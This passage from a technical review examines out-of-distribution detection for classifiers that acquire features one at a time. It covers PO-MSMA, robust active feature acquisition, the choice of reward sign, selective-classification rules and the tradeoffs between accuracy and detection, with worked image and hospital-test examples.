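Li and colleagues first compared PO-MSMA with MSMA on complete images, using the version of MSMA that models the ten norms with a Gaussian mixture. The table also includes results from Mahmood and colleagues for MSMA's other two versions, which model the norms differently. All values are AUROC in percent.

| ID images | OOD images | MSMA, Gaussian mixture | MSMA, flow | MSMA, nearest neighbours | PO-MSMA |
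|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 82.56 | 82.05 | 69.32 | 96.62 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 97.60 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 97.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.50 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 74.74 |
| MNIST | Omniglot (characters from many alphabets) | not reported | not reported | not reported | 99.55 |

PO-MSMA is much better on the first pair, about equal on the second and much worse on the third. On the third pair, it scores a random CIFAR-10 photograph as more anomalous than a random house number about 25% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the Gaussian-mixture version. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, catching 95% of the house numbers with PO-MSMA would mean wrongly flagging about 76% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

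Li and colleagues do not explain the loss. The choice of density model is an unlikely cause, since the flow version of MSMA models the norms in much the same way and reaches 96.7%. Complete images may have been rare or absent among the randomly masked training inputs. If each of the 1,024 pixel positions were observed with probability one half, for example, the training inputs would almost never include a complete image. But SVHN images are the same size, and a detector trained on them did well, so a lack of complete images could explain the loss only if it harms detection more for CIFAR-10.

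CIFAR-10 photographs are more varied than the house numbers in SVHN, and a network that has to learn gradients for every subset may have too little capacity to learn each one accurately. House numbers are also unusually easy to denoise. *DUO* (2026), a paper on detection with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed noisy SVHN images with less error than noisy CIFAR-10 images. The gradient is the change a denoiser makes to an image divided by σ², so SVHN images may have small gradient norms. MSMA can flag norms that are too small, but PO-MSMA could miss them if its fitted density is too broad at the low end. Plotting the norms for both datasets would help test this explanation.

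The cause of the improvement on the first pair is also unclear. It could be training on random masks, which may discourage the network from relying on a few pixels, or other differences between the two systems. PO-MSMA's 96.62% is below the published 99.4% that Mahmood and colleagues list for a tuned method based on likelihood ratios, although they could not reproduce that result.

These results don't measure how well the detector handles partial inputs, because every image in the comparison has the same mask, all ones. A detector that ignored the mask when scoring could do just as well. The results also don't set an upper limit on performance with partial inputs, since a real detector can improve when it loses uninformative features. A direct test would apply the same random masks to ID and OOD images and compare PO-MSMA with separate networks for a few of those masks. Li and colleagues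 instead tested PO-MSMA on pixels chosen by an acquisition agent and used the detector's output as a reward for that agent.

Those acquisition experiments did not use CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. In the 2024 version of their work, Li and Oliva keep the same detector but test it only with MNIST and FashionMNIST as ID data, so the weakness on CIFAR-10 remains unexplained.

### Newer detectors

Most later work on gradient-based detection has used complete inputs. *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching* (2023) applies the MSMA procedure with a different kind of noise, and *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) computes the norms for each patch of an image to locate anomalies.

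Other researchers have moved to diffusion models, which learn the same kind of gradient with more advanced networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) uses one such model for many ID datasets and fits a density to one or six summary statistics. *TASTE* (2026) takes the gradient from a public diffusion model at a single low noise level, step 50 of 1,000, because the estimates were less stable at lower noise levels and less informative at higher ones. A sensible update to PO-MSMA would replace its network with a diffusion model trained with random masks and leave the other steps unchanged.

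Detectors for incomplete inputs have mostly developed separately. *Regularized Contrastive Partial Multi-view Outlier Detection* (2024) handles inputs that are missing whole views, which are separate sets of features describing the same object. With a missing rate of 30%, its AUROC was between 94% and 99% in 12 tests on two image collections, higher than that of every method it was compared with. Losing a whole view is a simpler pattern than an arbitrary mask, because two views allow only three masks that leave any features observed.

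The closest alternative to PO-MSMA is ImAD, a 2024 method that trains imputation and detection together. Xiao and Fan describe it as the first end-to-end method for unsupervised anomaly detection with missing values, but they do not discuss PO-MSMA. ImAD can learn from incomplete training data, which makes it more practical for hospital records. However, it uses the same ball for every mask and flags any input whose projection lies outside it, so its false-alarm rate may vary more between masks than PO-MSMA's.

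PO-MSMA still has the advantage that it was tested on features an acquisition agent chose, while Xiao and Fan tested ImAD on values deleted by fixed rules or missing from the original data. There is too little evidence to say which would work better on three test results from a patient. For tabular data with a few dozen features, a Gaussian mixture with marginalization and tail probabilities is a simpler alternative that researchers should include in any comparison.

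## Do features chosen for classification also expose out-of-distribution inputs?

The pixels that best reveal an image's class can be worse for detecting out-of-distribution inputs than pixels picked at random. Li and colleagues found this in 2021, when they trained an agent to read house numbers and then gave it photographs of animals and vehicles. Adding a reward from the PO-MSMA detector during training fixed the problem, and the agent still classified about as well as before.

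Choosing features for classification can conflict with detecting OOD inputs because an acquisition policy avoids features that are already predictable. Li and Oliva argued in 2024 that acquiring a feature is wasteful if the observed features already determine its value. That holds for an ID input, but an OOD input may break the pattern that made the feature predictable. In the earlier two-bit example, a model of ID data can predict the second bit with certainty from the first, so an agent would have no reason to acquire the bit that exposes an OOD input.

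Images have features like this too. The digits in MNIST sit near the centre of a black square, so a corner pixel contains almost no information about which digit the image shows. But a bright corner is strong evidence that the image did not come from MNIST.

### How the robust agent buys pixels

The method, robust active feature acquisition, adds a detector to GSMRL, the earlier method of Li and Oliva. The agent relies on two other models that learn from ID images: PO-MSMA and a surrogate, which predicts the class from any set of pixels. An episode then runs as follows:

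1. The surrogate gives the agent the same side information as in GSMRL.
2. The agent chooses a group of pixels, then one pixel within that group.
3. The agent pays for the pixel, learns its value, and receives an intermediate reward equal to the fall in entropy of the label.
4. These steps repeat until the agent has spent its budget. The surrogate then predicts the class, and the agent receives a reward of minus the prediction loss.
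5. PO-MSMA computes how typical the acquired pixels are of ID images, and the agent receives a detection reward based on the result.

For example, suppose the agent can acquire three pixels. With ten equally likely digits, the entropy starts at ln 10, or 2.3. If the pixels lower it to 2.1, then 1.5, then 0.7, the intermediate rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, totaling 1.6. If the surrogate then gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8, the log loss is 0.2. Without a detector, the agent's total reward would be 1.4, minus the penalty for acquiring the pixels.

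The detection reward in the 2021 experiments is the log density of the ten gradient norms that PO-MSMA computes. For example, a log density of 5 would raise the total from 1.4 to 6.4. The 2024 version reverses the sign, so the total would fall to −3.6. In both cases the detection reward outweighs everything else. The published algorithms add the rewards together, and neither paper reports trying other weights.

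Li and Oliva prove that the intermediate rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged, but their proof does not cover the detection reward, which is meant to change the policy. The acquisition cost does not affect the policy here, because every pixel has the same cost and every episode acquires the same number of pixels.

The agent learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The original GSMRL trained a separate predictor alongside the agent, but Li and colleagues saw no benefit from this in early experiments and used the surrogate's own prediction instead. Any difference in accuracy between two agents with the same surrogate therefore comes from the pixels they chose.

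### Choosing a group first

To narrow the agent's choice among the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, Li and colleagues sort them by mutual information with the label, I(x_i; y), which measures how much knowing one pixel alone reduces uncertainty about the class. They divide the sorted list into equal groups and use the same groups for every image. The probability of acquiring a pixel is the probability of choosing its group times the probability of choosing that pixel within the group. With 28 groups of 28 pixels, for example, the agent's network needs 56 outputs instead of 784.

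On a smaller version of MNIST, agents with and without groups classified about equally well. On full-size images, Li and Oliva later found that grouping improved accuracy, especially at low budgets. Their grouping also did better than grouping pixels at random, by row, or by how they vary together. Early on, the agent acquired features mostly from the groups with the highest mutual information, which contain pixels near the centre.

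This ordering suits classification better than detection. MNIST's black margins fall into the least informative groups, although those pixels could expose an unfamiliar image. The agent can still acquire them, and they are grouped together, but only the detection reward gives it a reason to do so.

### Datasets and baselines

The experiments used three pairs of image collections:

| ID images | OOD images | Surrogate | Tasks | Reported in |
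|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Omniglot (characters from many alphabets) | ACFlow | Classification, reconstruction | 2021, 2024 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST | ACFlow | Classification, reconstruction | 2021, 2024 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | Partial-input classifier | Classification | 2021 |

GSMRL uses ACFlow as its generative model. Li and colleagues had trouble training ACFlow on SVHN, where it could not balance modelling the images against predicting the digits. They replaced it with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which they adapted to take a masked image and its mask. This classifier cannot estimate the missing pixels, so the SVHN agent received only the class probabilities as side information. SVHN images are in colour, and each acquisition reveals all three colour values of a pixel.

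The robust agent was compared with two others. One was GSMRL, modified to use the same pixel groups and a fixed budget. The other acquired pixels at random, and its results were averaged over five runs. The comparison with GSMRL is well controlled because the two agents differ only in the detection reward.

Other AFA methods were too slow or unstable for full-size images. EDDI, a greedy method, estimates the value of every remaining pixel before it acquires the next one, so acquiring 50 of an image's 784 pixels would take about 38,000 estimates. JAFA, which learns without a surrogate, had difficulty converging on MNIST.

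However, some comparisons that would take little compute are missing. ACFlow already computes the density of the acquired pixels, which could serve as an OOD score without further training. Using the same grid of pixels for every image would have shown whether adapting the choice to the image improves detection. Training an agent with only the detection reward would have shown how much the classification reward reduces detection performance.

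### What the detection reward changed

Both trained agents classified much more accurately than the random policy. The robust agent was about as accurate as GSMRL and sometimes more accurate, although Li and colleagues had expected the detection reward to reduce accuracy somewhat. Its AUROC was clearly higher than GSMRL's. In 2024, Li and Oliva described the same pattern for MNIST and FashionMNIST.

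Both papers plot accuracy and AUROC against the number of acquired pixels but do not tabulate the values. They call the improvement in detection significant without reporting a statistical test. The size of the gain at a particular budget is therefore much less certain than its direction.

Accuracy probably held up partly because the budgets allowed more features than classification needed. In the examples that both papers show, the predicted class became nearly certain after the agent had acquired only a few features. After that, little entropy remains to be removed, so GSMRL's choice of the next pixel makes almost no difference to classification. With the detection reward, the agent can use the rest of its budget to help detect out-of-distribution inputs. If this explanation is right, classification and detection should compete more when the budget runs out before the class is clear.

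The small differences in accuracy may also be noise. The papers mention five runs for the random policy but don't give the number of runs for the trained agents. Schütz and colleagues found in their 2025 benchmark that many reinforcement-learning agents for AFA vary widely from run to run.

### Why random pixels beat GSMRL on house numbers

With SVHN as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, GSMRL had a lower AUROC than the random policy. Both used the same detector, PO-MSMA, which separates this pair of datasets well when it has every pixel, so GSMRL's choice of pixels somehow lowered the AUROC. The robust agent did better than either policy.

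Li and colleagues believe the reason is that different pixels are informative for classification and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. This is plausible because an agent reading a house number needs pixels that tell a 3 from an 8, and these probably lie close together near the middle of the image. Random pixels cover the whole frame, including the plain walls and door plates around the digits, which look unlike most CIFAR-10 photographs.

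But PO-MSMA also learned from random masks, so the random policy gives it masks like those it was trained on, while GSMRL gives it masks that may have been rare in training. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification*, by Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), describes the same weakness in classifiers, where a single model that has to work with every subset of features can do worse on a particular subset than a model trained for that subset alone. The pixels GSMRL chose might contain enough information to detect CIFAR-10 photographs even if PO-MSMA estimated their gradients poorly.

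The robust agent's masks were not random either, yet it did better than the random policy, so unfamiliar masks cannot be a problem for every trained agent. However, its reward came from PO-MSMA, so it could have learned to select pixels that help detect out-of-distribution inputs in general, or pixels that PO-MSMA in particular handles well.

A researcher could test these explanations by retraining the detector on the masks that GSMRL produces and scoring the same pixels again. If AUROC rose above that of the random policy, the masks caused the earlier low score, and if it stayed low, the pixels did. Aronsson and colleagues note that AFA researchers already train predictors either on random masks or on the masks that arise as the policy learns. Detectors could be trained in either way too.

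The SVHN result is the only direct evidence in these papers that features chosen for classification can be worse for detection than random ones. It comes from one pair of datasets in the 2021 paper, and the 2024 paper omits SVHN. The improvement from the detection reward has somewhat broader support because it appeared on all three pairs.

### When the goal is to reconstruct the image

In another set of experiments, the agent's task was to acquire the pixels from which the surrogate could best fill in the rest of the image, rather than to predict a class. The reward for each acquisition was the increase in average log likelihood per unobserved pixel, and the final reward depended on the mean squared error of the reconstruction.

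The detection reward again raised AUROC on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, most at low budgets, while the reconstruction error stayed close to GSMRL's. An agent trained for reconstruction still avoids pixels it can predict, which are the ones that would test the reconstruction. Reconstruction may therefore not suit detection better than classification does, even though it requires the agent to learn about the whole image.

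Neither paper explains why the gains were largest at low budgets. The choice of pixels matters less as the budget grows, because two sets of several hundred pixels overlap heavily, while two sets of ten can be very different. AUROC also cannot exceed 1, which leaves less room for improvement once the detector has enough pixels to do well.

### Should the agent look for ordinary pixels or suspicious ones?

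In 2021, Li and colleagues mainly rewarded the agent for pixels with a high likelihood under PO-MSMA, which make an image look in-distribution. They reasoned that this would reduce false alarms, while rewarding a low likelihood would reduce misses. In 2024, Li and Oliva rewarded a low likelihood, arguing that the agent should acquire features that lead to a high OOD score.

These instructions are opposites, but both improved detection in a direct comparison in the 2021 paper. Accuracy fell only slightly, if at all, with either sign.

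The reasons given for each sign do not explain this result. If the reward lowered the scores of ID images, a threshold set in advance would produce fewer false alarms. But AUROC would not change if the reward lowered ID and OOD scores by the same amount.

The argument for the 2024 version also seems to depend on the agent training on OOD images, which it almost certainly does not do. PO-MSMA learns only from ID data. The agent's prediction reward requires a correct label from the known classes, which an OOD image lacks. Neither paper describes any OOD images in training. The 2024 reward therefore encourages the agent to make ID images look OOD during training, which by itself would increase false alarms.

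To see what the reward does on ID images, suppose the agent always buys the same pixels and PO-MSMA's density is exact. The average reward in the 2021 version is then:

E[log p(s₁, …, s₁₀ | m)] = −h(s₁, …, s₁₀ | m)

Here h is the entropy of the ten norms among ID images with mask m. The 2021 reward thus favours pixels whose norms vary little across ID images, while the 2024 reward favours pixels whose norms vary a lot. Neither reward depends on how OOD images would score.

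A simplified case shows how both could help. Suppose there are three possible sets of pixels, and the detector computes one number instead of ten from each set. This number is normally distributed for ID images and has a higher mean for OOD images.

| Set of pixels | Standard deviation in ID images | Average log density in ID images | Shift in OOD images, in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
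| A | 0.5 | −0.73 | 2 | 0.86 |
| B | 1 | −1.42 | 1 | 0.64 |
| C | 2 | −2.11 | 2 | 0.86 |

If an agent trained only to classify acquires set B, its AUROC is 0.64. A strong enough reward for high likelihood would make it acquire set A instead, and a strong enough reward for low likelihood would make it acquire set C. Either change would raise AUROC to 0.86. But if the shifts for sets A, B and C were 1, 2 and 1, either reward would lower AUROC from 0.86 to 0.64. The training data determine the table's second and third columns but contain no information about the fourth.

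There is a good case for the 2021 sign when some features barely vary. If an MNIST pixel is black in every training image, it adds nothing to the gradient norms of any ID image, so acquiring it tends to raise the likelihood. If that pixel is white (value 1) in an OOD image, its exact gradient at the lowest noise level would be −1/0.01², or −10,000. The agent cannot have acquired only such pixels, since its accuracy would have collapsed, but a few of them could improve detection considerably.

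The 2024 sign may help because the agent adapts to what it finds. Suppose a new disease affects only the liver, and the first liver test is abnormal. A policy that looks for abnormal results would order more liver tests, which would raise the patient's score further. It would also follow up slightly odd results in ID patients, but would usually find less. A policy that looks for normal results might order kidney tests instead and miss the disease. If an OOD patient's results were all slightly off, no test would give a normal result, so the 2021 sign could work well too. This is a conjecture that neither paper tests.

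The agent's choice of mask could also raise AUROC by itself, as in the earlier examples of pooled masks. With the 2021 sign, the agent learns to choose masks with low average OOD scores for ID images, but it may choose masks with higher averages for OOD images because their pixel values differ. A researcher could check for this by scoring each OOD image on the pixels the agent chose for a random ID image. If AUROC stayed high, the pixels themselves would be informative.

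It is also unclear whether Li and Oliva retrained the agents after changing the sign, because they describe the classification results in almost the same words as in 2021. The natural place to check would be the component that connects the detector to the agent, which is included in the code released with the 2024 paper.

A more consistent reward would add to the agent's total when an OOD input gets a high OOD score and subtract from it when an ID input does. This would require OOD examples during training. The agent would learn to find the differences in those examples, which might not help it detect other kinds of OOD input. In the earlier experiments by Li, Lu and colleagues, the directions that best exposed one kind of unfamiliar photograph made others harder to detect.

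### How far the results extend

The experiments used only small images, whose pixels differ from hospital tests in two important ways. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so an agent can skip most of them and lose little, whereas a kidney test is a poor substitute for a liver test. Pixels also all cost the same, while a scan may cost a hundred times as much as a blood test. The experiments therefore never required the agent to decide whether a suspicious case justified a more expensive measurement.

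The fixed budget made the comparison cleaner, but it meant the agent did not have to decide when to stop, as it might in practice. Because the agent receives the detection reward only after acquiring its last pixel, it has no direct incentive to find revealing pixels early. An agent trained to acquire 100 pixels might leave the revealing ones until the end. If a user interrupted it after 20, detection could be worse than with an agent trained for a budget of 20.

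The code that Li and Oliva released would allow some of these tests. It contains the detector, the random and hierarchical agents, and environments for agents that have a fixed budget and for agents that are penalized a set amount per feature and can stop early. It also has environments for tabular data, although the published detection experiments use only images. The code has not been updated since it was uploaded and requires TensorFlow 1.14, a 2019 version of the machine-learning library, so running it on a current computer would take some work.

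As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication, and no AFA method by other researchers with a reported AUROC for OOD inputs. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-Varying Feature Settings* deals with the distribution shift an agent causes by ordering different tests from the ones doctors ordered in the past. That shift can occur even when the patients themselves are not unusual.

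In the closest later work, Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues also gave an acquisition policy a goal besides accuracy. They measured epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more training data could remove, by how much a classifier's prediction differs from those of similar classifiers with different random starts or training samples. Their policy subtracts this uncertainty, multiplied by a weight λ, from the value of each candidate feature. It therefore favours features on which the classifiers agree when λ is positive and avoids them when λ is negative.

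Averaged over five tabular datasets and seven budgets, uncertainty was 0.025 with negative weights, 0.009 with no weight and 0.001 with positive weights. Accuracy was 66.6% in all three cases. The results varied too much between settings for the differences in uncertainty to be reliable. As with the detection reward, adding a second goal changed which features the agent acquired, with little effect on accuracy.

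Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues also report that epistemic uncertainty rises when the data shift away from the training distribution, so it could serve as an OOD score for partial inputs without a generative model. Their main experiments measure accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), but not how well the uncertainty separates ID from OOD inputs.

Their comparison with random features also applies to detection. On Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes, a method called VIP was the most accurate of those tested, but it did almost as well when random choices replaced its policy, so its success was due to the classifier rather than the choice of features. A detector could likewise have a high AUROC with pixels that a trained agent selected and do just as well with random ones, so a random policy is an essential baseline.

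## What does detection cost in accuracy?

Detecting OOD inputs has three drawbacks, as the liver-enzyme example showed. The model gives more wrong answers when it uses its feature budget on features that reveal OOD inputs, it leaves ID inputs unanswered when it flags them, and it has to acquire extra features. The robust agent of Li and colleagues classified about as well as GSMRL, but that result concerns only wrong answers, because both agents acquired the same fixed number of pixels and neither could decline to answer.

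### A budget too small for both

Suppose a hospital can choose from three tests, each of which measures one feature. Feature 1 alone gives 90% accuracy on known diseases, and features 1 and 2 together give 98%. Only feature 3 helps detect OOD patients, with an AUROC of 0.95, and it doesn't improve classification. If the hospital can measure only two features, it can choose features 1 and 2 for 98% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5, or features 1 and 3 for 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95. If it can measure all three, it can have 98% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95, as long as feature 2 adds no noise to the OOD score.

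When the budget is two, the choice between features 2 and 3 depends on the weight given to detection. If the agent maximises accuracy plus w times AUROC, acquiring feature 2 scores 0.98 + 0.5w and acquiring feature 3 scores 0.90 + 0.95w. The scores are equal at w = 0.08/0.45, or about 0.18. The agent acquires feature 2 below that weight and feature 3 above it. Raising w slightly past 0.18 therefore lowers accuracy by 8 points, while even a large change that doesn't cross 0.18 has no effect. An experiment that tries only one weight can't show how close the agent is to switching.

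The conflict is smaller if the agent can choose different features for different patients. Suppose feature 1 settles the diagnosis for 80% of ID patients and leaves two equally likely diseases for the other 20%, so overall accuracy is 90%. Feature 2 raises accuracy on the unclear cases from 50% to 90% and doesn't help with the rest. The agent can then acquire feature 2 for the unclear cases and feature 3 for everyone else.

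| Features bought | Accuracy | AUROC | Average number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 98% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 90% | 0.95 | 2 |
| 1, then 2 if the diagnosis is unclear and 3 if not | 98% | 0.91 | 2 |
| 1 and 3, then 2 if the diagnosis is unclear | 98% | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 98% | 0.95 | 3 |

The 0.91 assumes that feature 3 is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, that feature 1 looks the same in OOD patients as in ID patients, and that a patient without feature 3 gets a neutral score. Despite this overall figure, the detector does no better than chance on the one in five OOD patients who take the route without feature 3. It would entirely miss a new disease that always made feature 1 ambiguous.

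Detection also lowers accuracy less when features are redundant. If feature 3 overlapped with feature 2, so that features 1 and 3 together gave 96% accuracy, detection would lower accuracy by 2 points instead of 8, and the agent would switch at a weight of about 0.04. If feature 1 already contained all the information in feature 2, detection wouldn't lower accuracy at all. Detection is therefore likely to lower accuracy less with pixels, which are often redundant, than with hospital tests.

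### Paying for more features

Running all three tests on each of 10,000 patients takes 10,000 more tests than running two. Measuring feature 2 only in the unclear cases adds 2,000 tests instead, and gives the same accuracy and AUROC as running all three. A soft budget allows this, but a hard limit of two tests per patient does not.

An agent trained on the ordinary AFA objective would never buy feature 3, though, because that feature does nothing to reduce the loss.

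Whether feature 3 is worth its price depends on how common OOD patients are. Under the same normal model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 75% of OOD patients when the threshold is set to give 5% false alarms. The hospital then runs the test for feature 3 about 130 times for each OOD patient it catches if one patient in a hundred is OOD, and about 1,300 times if one in a thousand is.

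### Answers lost to false alarms

In the earlier example with normal scores, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 wrongly flagged 36% of ID patients when set to catch 95% of OOD patients. Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate and the hospital withholds the classifier's answer for every flagged patient. If flags and errors are independent, 0.64 × 0.95, or about 61%, of ID patients get a correct answer, 3% get a wrong answer, and 36% get no answer.

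Independence is a strong assumption, but the share of correct answers stays near 60% without it, because false alarms outnumber the classifier's errors by seven to one. If every patient the classifier would get wrong is flagged, the system answers 64% correctly and none wrongly. If none of them is flagged, it answers 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Raising the threshold until only 5% of ID patients are flagged brings correct answers back to about 90%, but the detector then misses 36% of OOD patients.

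Rejecting so many patients may barely lower the error rate among those who do get an answer. Suppose 1% of patients are OOD, and any answer to an OOD patient counts as wrong. Without a detector, 6.0% of answers are wrong. With the detector set to catch 95% of OOD patients, and assuming errors are independent of which patients it flags, the hospital answers 63% of patients and 5.1% of those answers are wrong. The improvement is small because, when OOD patients are rare, most wrong answers are misdiagnoses of in-distribution patients, which an OOD detector isn't designed to find. If half the patients were OOD, the same detector would cut the share of wrong answers from 52.5% to about 12%.

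### Measures that combine accuracy and detection

AUROC measures how well a system separates known inputs from unknown ones. As *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out, it doesn't measure how well the classifier does on the known classes. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which covers both. Its vertical axis is the correct classification rate, the share of ID inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. Its horizontal axis is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts, called the false positive rate in papers on the curve and the miss rate in this report.

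For the 95%-accurate classifier above, the correct classification rate is 61% at a miss rate of 5% and 90% at a miss rate of 36%. The right-hand end of the curve is always the classifier's ordinary accuracy, here 95%, because the system accepts every input at that point. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) uses the curve for patients whose diseases are absent from the training data, and compares methods by their correct classification rate at a chosen miss rate, which is close to the decision a hospital faces.

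Some researchers report the area under the OSCR curve. If flags and errors are independent, this area equals accuracy times AUROC, or 0.95 × 0.92 ≈ 0.87 here. For the budget of two, features 1 and 2 give 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49, and features 1 and 3 give 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86. The second pair scores much higher, even though a hospital that sees one OOD patient in ten thousand would sensibly prefer the first pair for its extra 8 points of accuracy. *GHOST* (2025) warns that the area shares many of AUROC's problems because it combines all thresholds. It adds the miss rate at one threshold, where the correct classification rate has fallen to 95% of ordinary accuracy. In the example, that miss rate is 36%.

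In selective classification, a classifier may decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk as the average loss on those answers. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In its original form, the curve includes only ID inputs, so abstaining is useful only when the classifier is likely to be wrong.

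Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, work out the best rule when the system should abstain both on likely errors and on OOD inputs. They minimise (1 − β) times the selective risk on ID inputs plus β times the share of OOD inputs accepted, while accepting at least a share t of ID inputs. The best classifier is the one that would be best without any OOD inputs. The system then abstains when this score is above a threshold:

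s(x) = r(x) + (βt/(1 − β)) · q(x)/p(x)

Here r(x) is the classifier's expected loss on x if x is ID, and q(x)/p(x) is the likelihood ratio from the best OOD detector. With β = 0.5 and t = 0.8, the ratio is multiplied by 0.8. A patient with a 30% chance of misdiagnosis and a ratio of 0.1 scores 0.38, while a patient with a 1% chance of misdiagnosis and a ratio of 2 scores 1.61. The second patient is turned away first, whereas a rule based on confidence alone would turn away the patient with the 30% chance of misdiagnosis first.

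Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, had reached a rule with the same two components. They limit the share of all inputs, ID and OOD together, that the system may reject. They also show that confidence alone can fail. Suppose there are four known diseases and, for every patient, each is equally likely if the disease is a known one. The classifier's highest probability is then 25% for everyone, whether the chance of an unknown disease is 1% or 99%, so no threshold on that probability can identify which patients to reject.

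These derivations don't require a complete input, so the same rule holds for x_o and its mask. In active feature acquisition, the rule also suggests which test to run before abstaining. If r(x_o) is high and the ratio is low, the next test should be one that separates known diseases. If r(x_o) is low and the ratio could still change a lot, the next test should be one like feature 3.

The likelihood ratio is the hardest part to estimate. Franc and colleagues prove that this joint problem, like detection alone, is not learnable in general from ID data. Their method also uses unlabelled inputs, such as those a classifier receives in use, which contain an unknown mixture of ID and OOD cases. If a hospital bought features one at a time, those records would be missing some features, and it could estimate the ratio only for the masks its policy had produced.

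### Do more accurate classifiers detect better?

For a while the evidence suggested that accuracy and detection improve together. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on some classes of standard image datasets and held out the rest, for example training on six classes of MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10 and holding out four. Across three methods and several datasets, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the held-out ones correlated at 0.95. Some of that correlation probably reflects the datasets, since an easy one like MNIST makes both tasks easier.

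They then tested classifiers of many designs, all trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, on two sets of 1,000 other categories. The correlation was 0.88 for categories similar to the training classes and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both. They also improved a simple detector by making its classifier more accurate, using longer training, more varied images and label smoothing, which softens the training labels. The improved detector matched or beat much more elaborate methods.

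Their explanation was that more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, so low confidence is a better sign of an unfamiliar class. But calibration means that a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right on inputs like those it was trained on. It doesn't guarantee low confidence on other inputs, as the example with four diseases shows.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports a more controlled test of 56 models that shared a network (ResNet-50) and training data (ImageNet) but differed in how they were trained. The study applied 21 detectors to each model and tested them on eight OOD datasets. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 among models with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level reached by the original training recipe, and −0.08 among more accurate models. Most of the less accurate models had been trained to resist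 deliberately altered images, so the positive correlation may not hold for models trained in other ways.

A correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, which on its own shows only that accuracy no longer predicts detection. The large losses come from particular training recipes. The table gives AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets. The first row is a model from the resistance-training series with the alterations set to zero, which is equivalent to ordinary training.

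| Training recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 0.889 |
| AugMix (mixes altered copies of one image) | 77.6% | 0.897 |
| MixUp (blends two images and their labels) | 77.6% | 0.841 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels) | 78.6% | 0.797 |
| TorchVision 2 (MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing and more) | 80.9% | 0.743 |

AugMix and MixUp reach the same accuracy, but their AUROC differs by more than 0.05, so higher accuracy doesn't have to hurt detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 compress the network's internal representations into a smaller space, which makes the scores of ID and OOD images overlap more. AugMix leaves each image with a single label, which may be why it avoids the problem.

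The choice of detector matters as much as the training recipe. The combination of model and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the model alone and 7% for the detector alone. Detectors tuned to ordinary training, such as SCALE and ReAct, were excellent on some models and mediocre on others. Detectors based on distances or statistics of the representation were more consistent across models.

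This study also gives some evidence on whether flags and errors are independent. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from several layers of the network, separated correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, so the 61% calculation is about right for a detector like that. The classifier's highest probability, used as the score, had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same task, so its false alarms fall largely on images the classifier would have got wrong anyway. But this score was worse at separating OOD images from misclassified ID images (AUROC 0.68) than from correctly classified ones (0.91), while GRAM had 0.90 for both.

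Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers, using four training datasets and three training methods, and ranked the scores by the area under risk–coverage curves. Simple scores based on the classifier's probabilities were best at finding its mistakes. For detecting OOD images with convolutional networks, the best scores were based on the raw class scores when the images resembled the training classes, and on the geometry of the representation when they did not. On fine-tuned vision transformers, scores that measure how badly a simple model reconstructs the representation did best on many of the OOD sets. The same score is therefore rarely the best choice for both finding mistakes and detecting OOD images, which supports the two-part rule of Franc and colleagues.

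They also measured how tightly each network clusters its training classes. The same detectors tended to work best on networks with similar clustering, even after controlling for performance on in-distribution data. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't capture everything about a classifier that matters for detection. They could use the clustering measurements of one convolutional network to shortlist good detectors for another, but on a collection of ImageNet models the shortlists were no better than random ones of the same size.

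### Training with outlier examples

A classifier can also learn from examples of what it should reject. Dhamija and colleagues train on outliers alongside the known classes and push the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for each outlier. Their loss for an outlier is the average of −log(probability) over those classes. With ten classes, the loss is lowest, at 2.30, when each class gets 10%, and it rises to 4.15 when one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. A second version also shrinks the network's internal representation of outliers towards zero while keeping that of known inputs above a minimum length.

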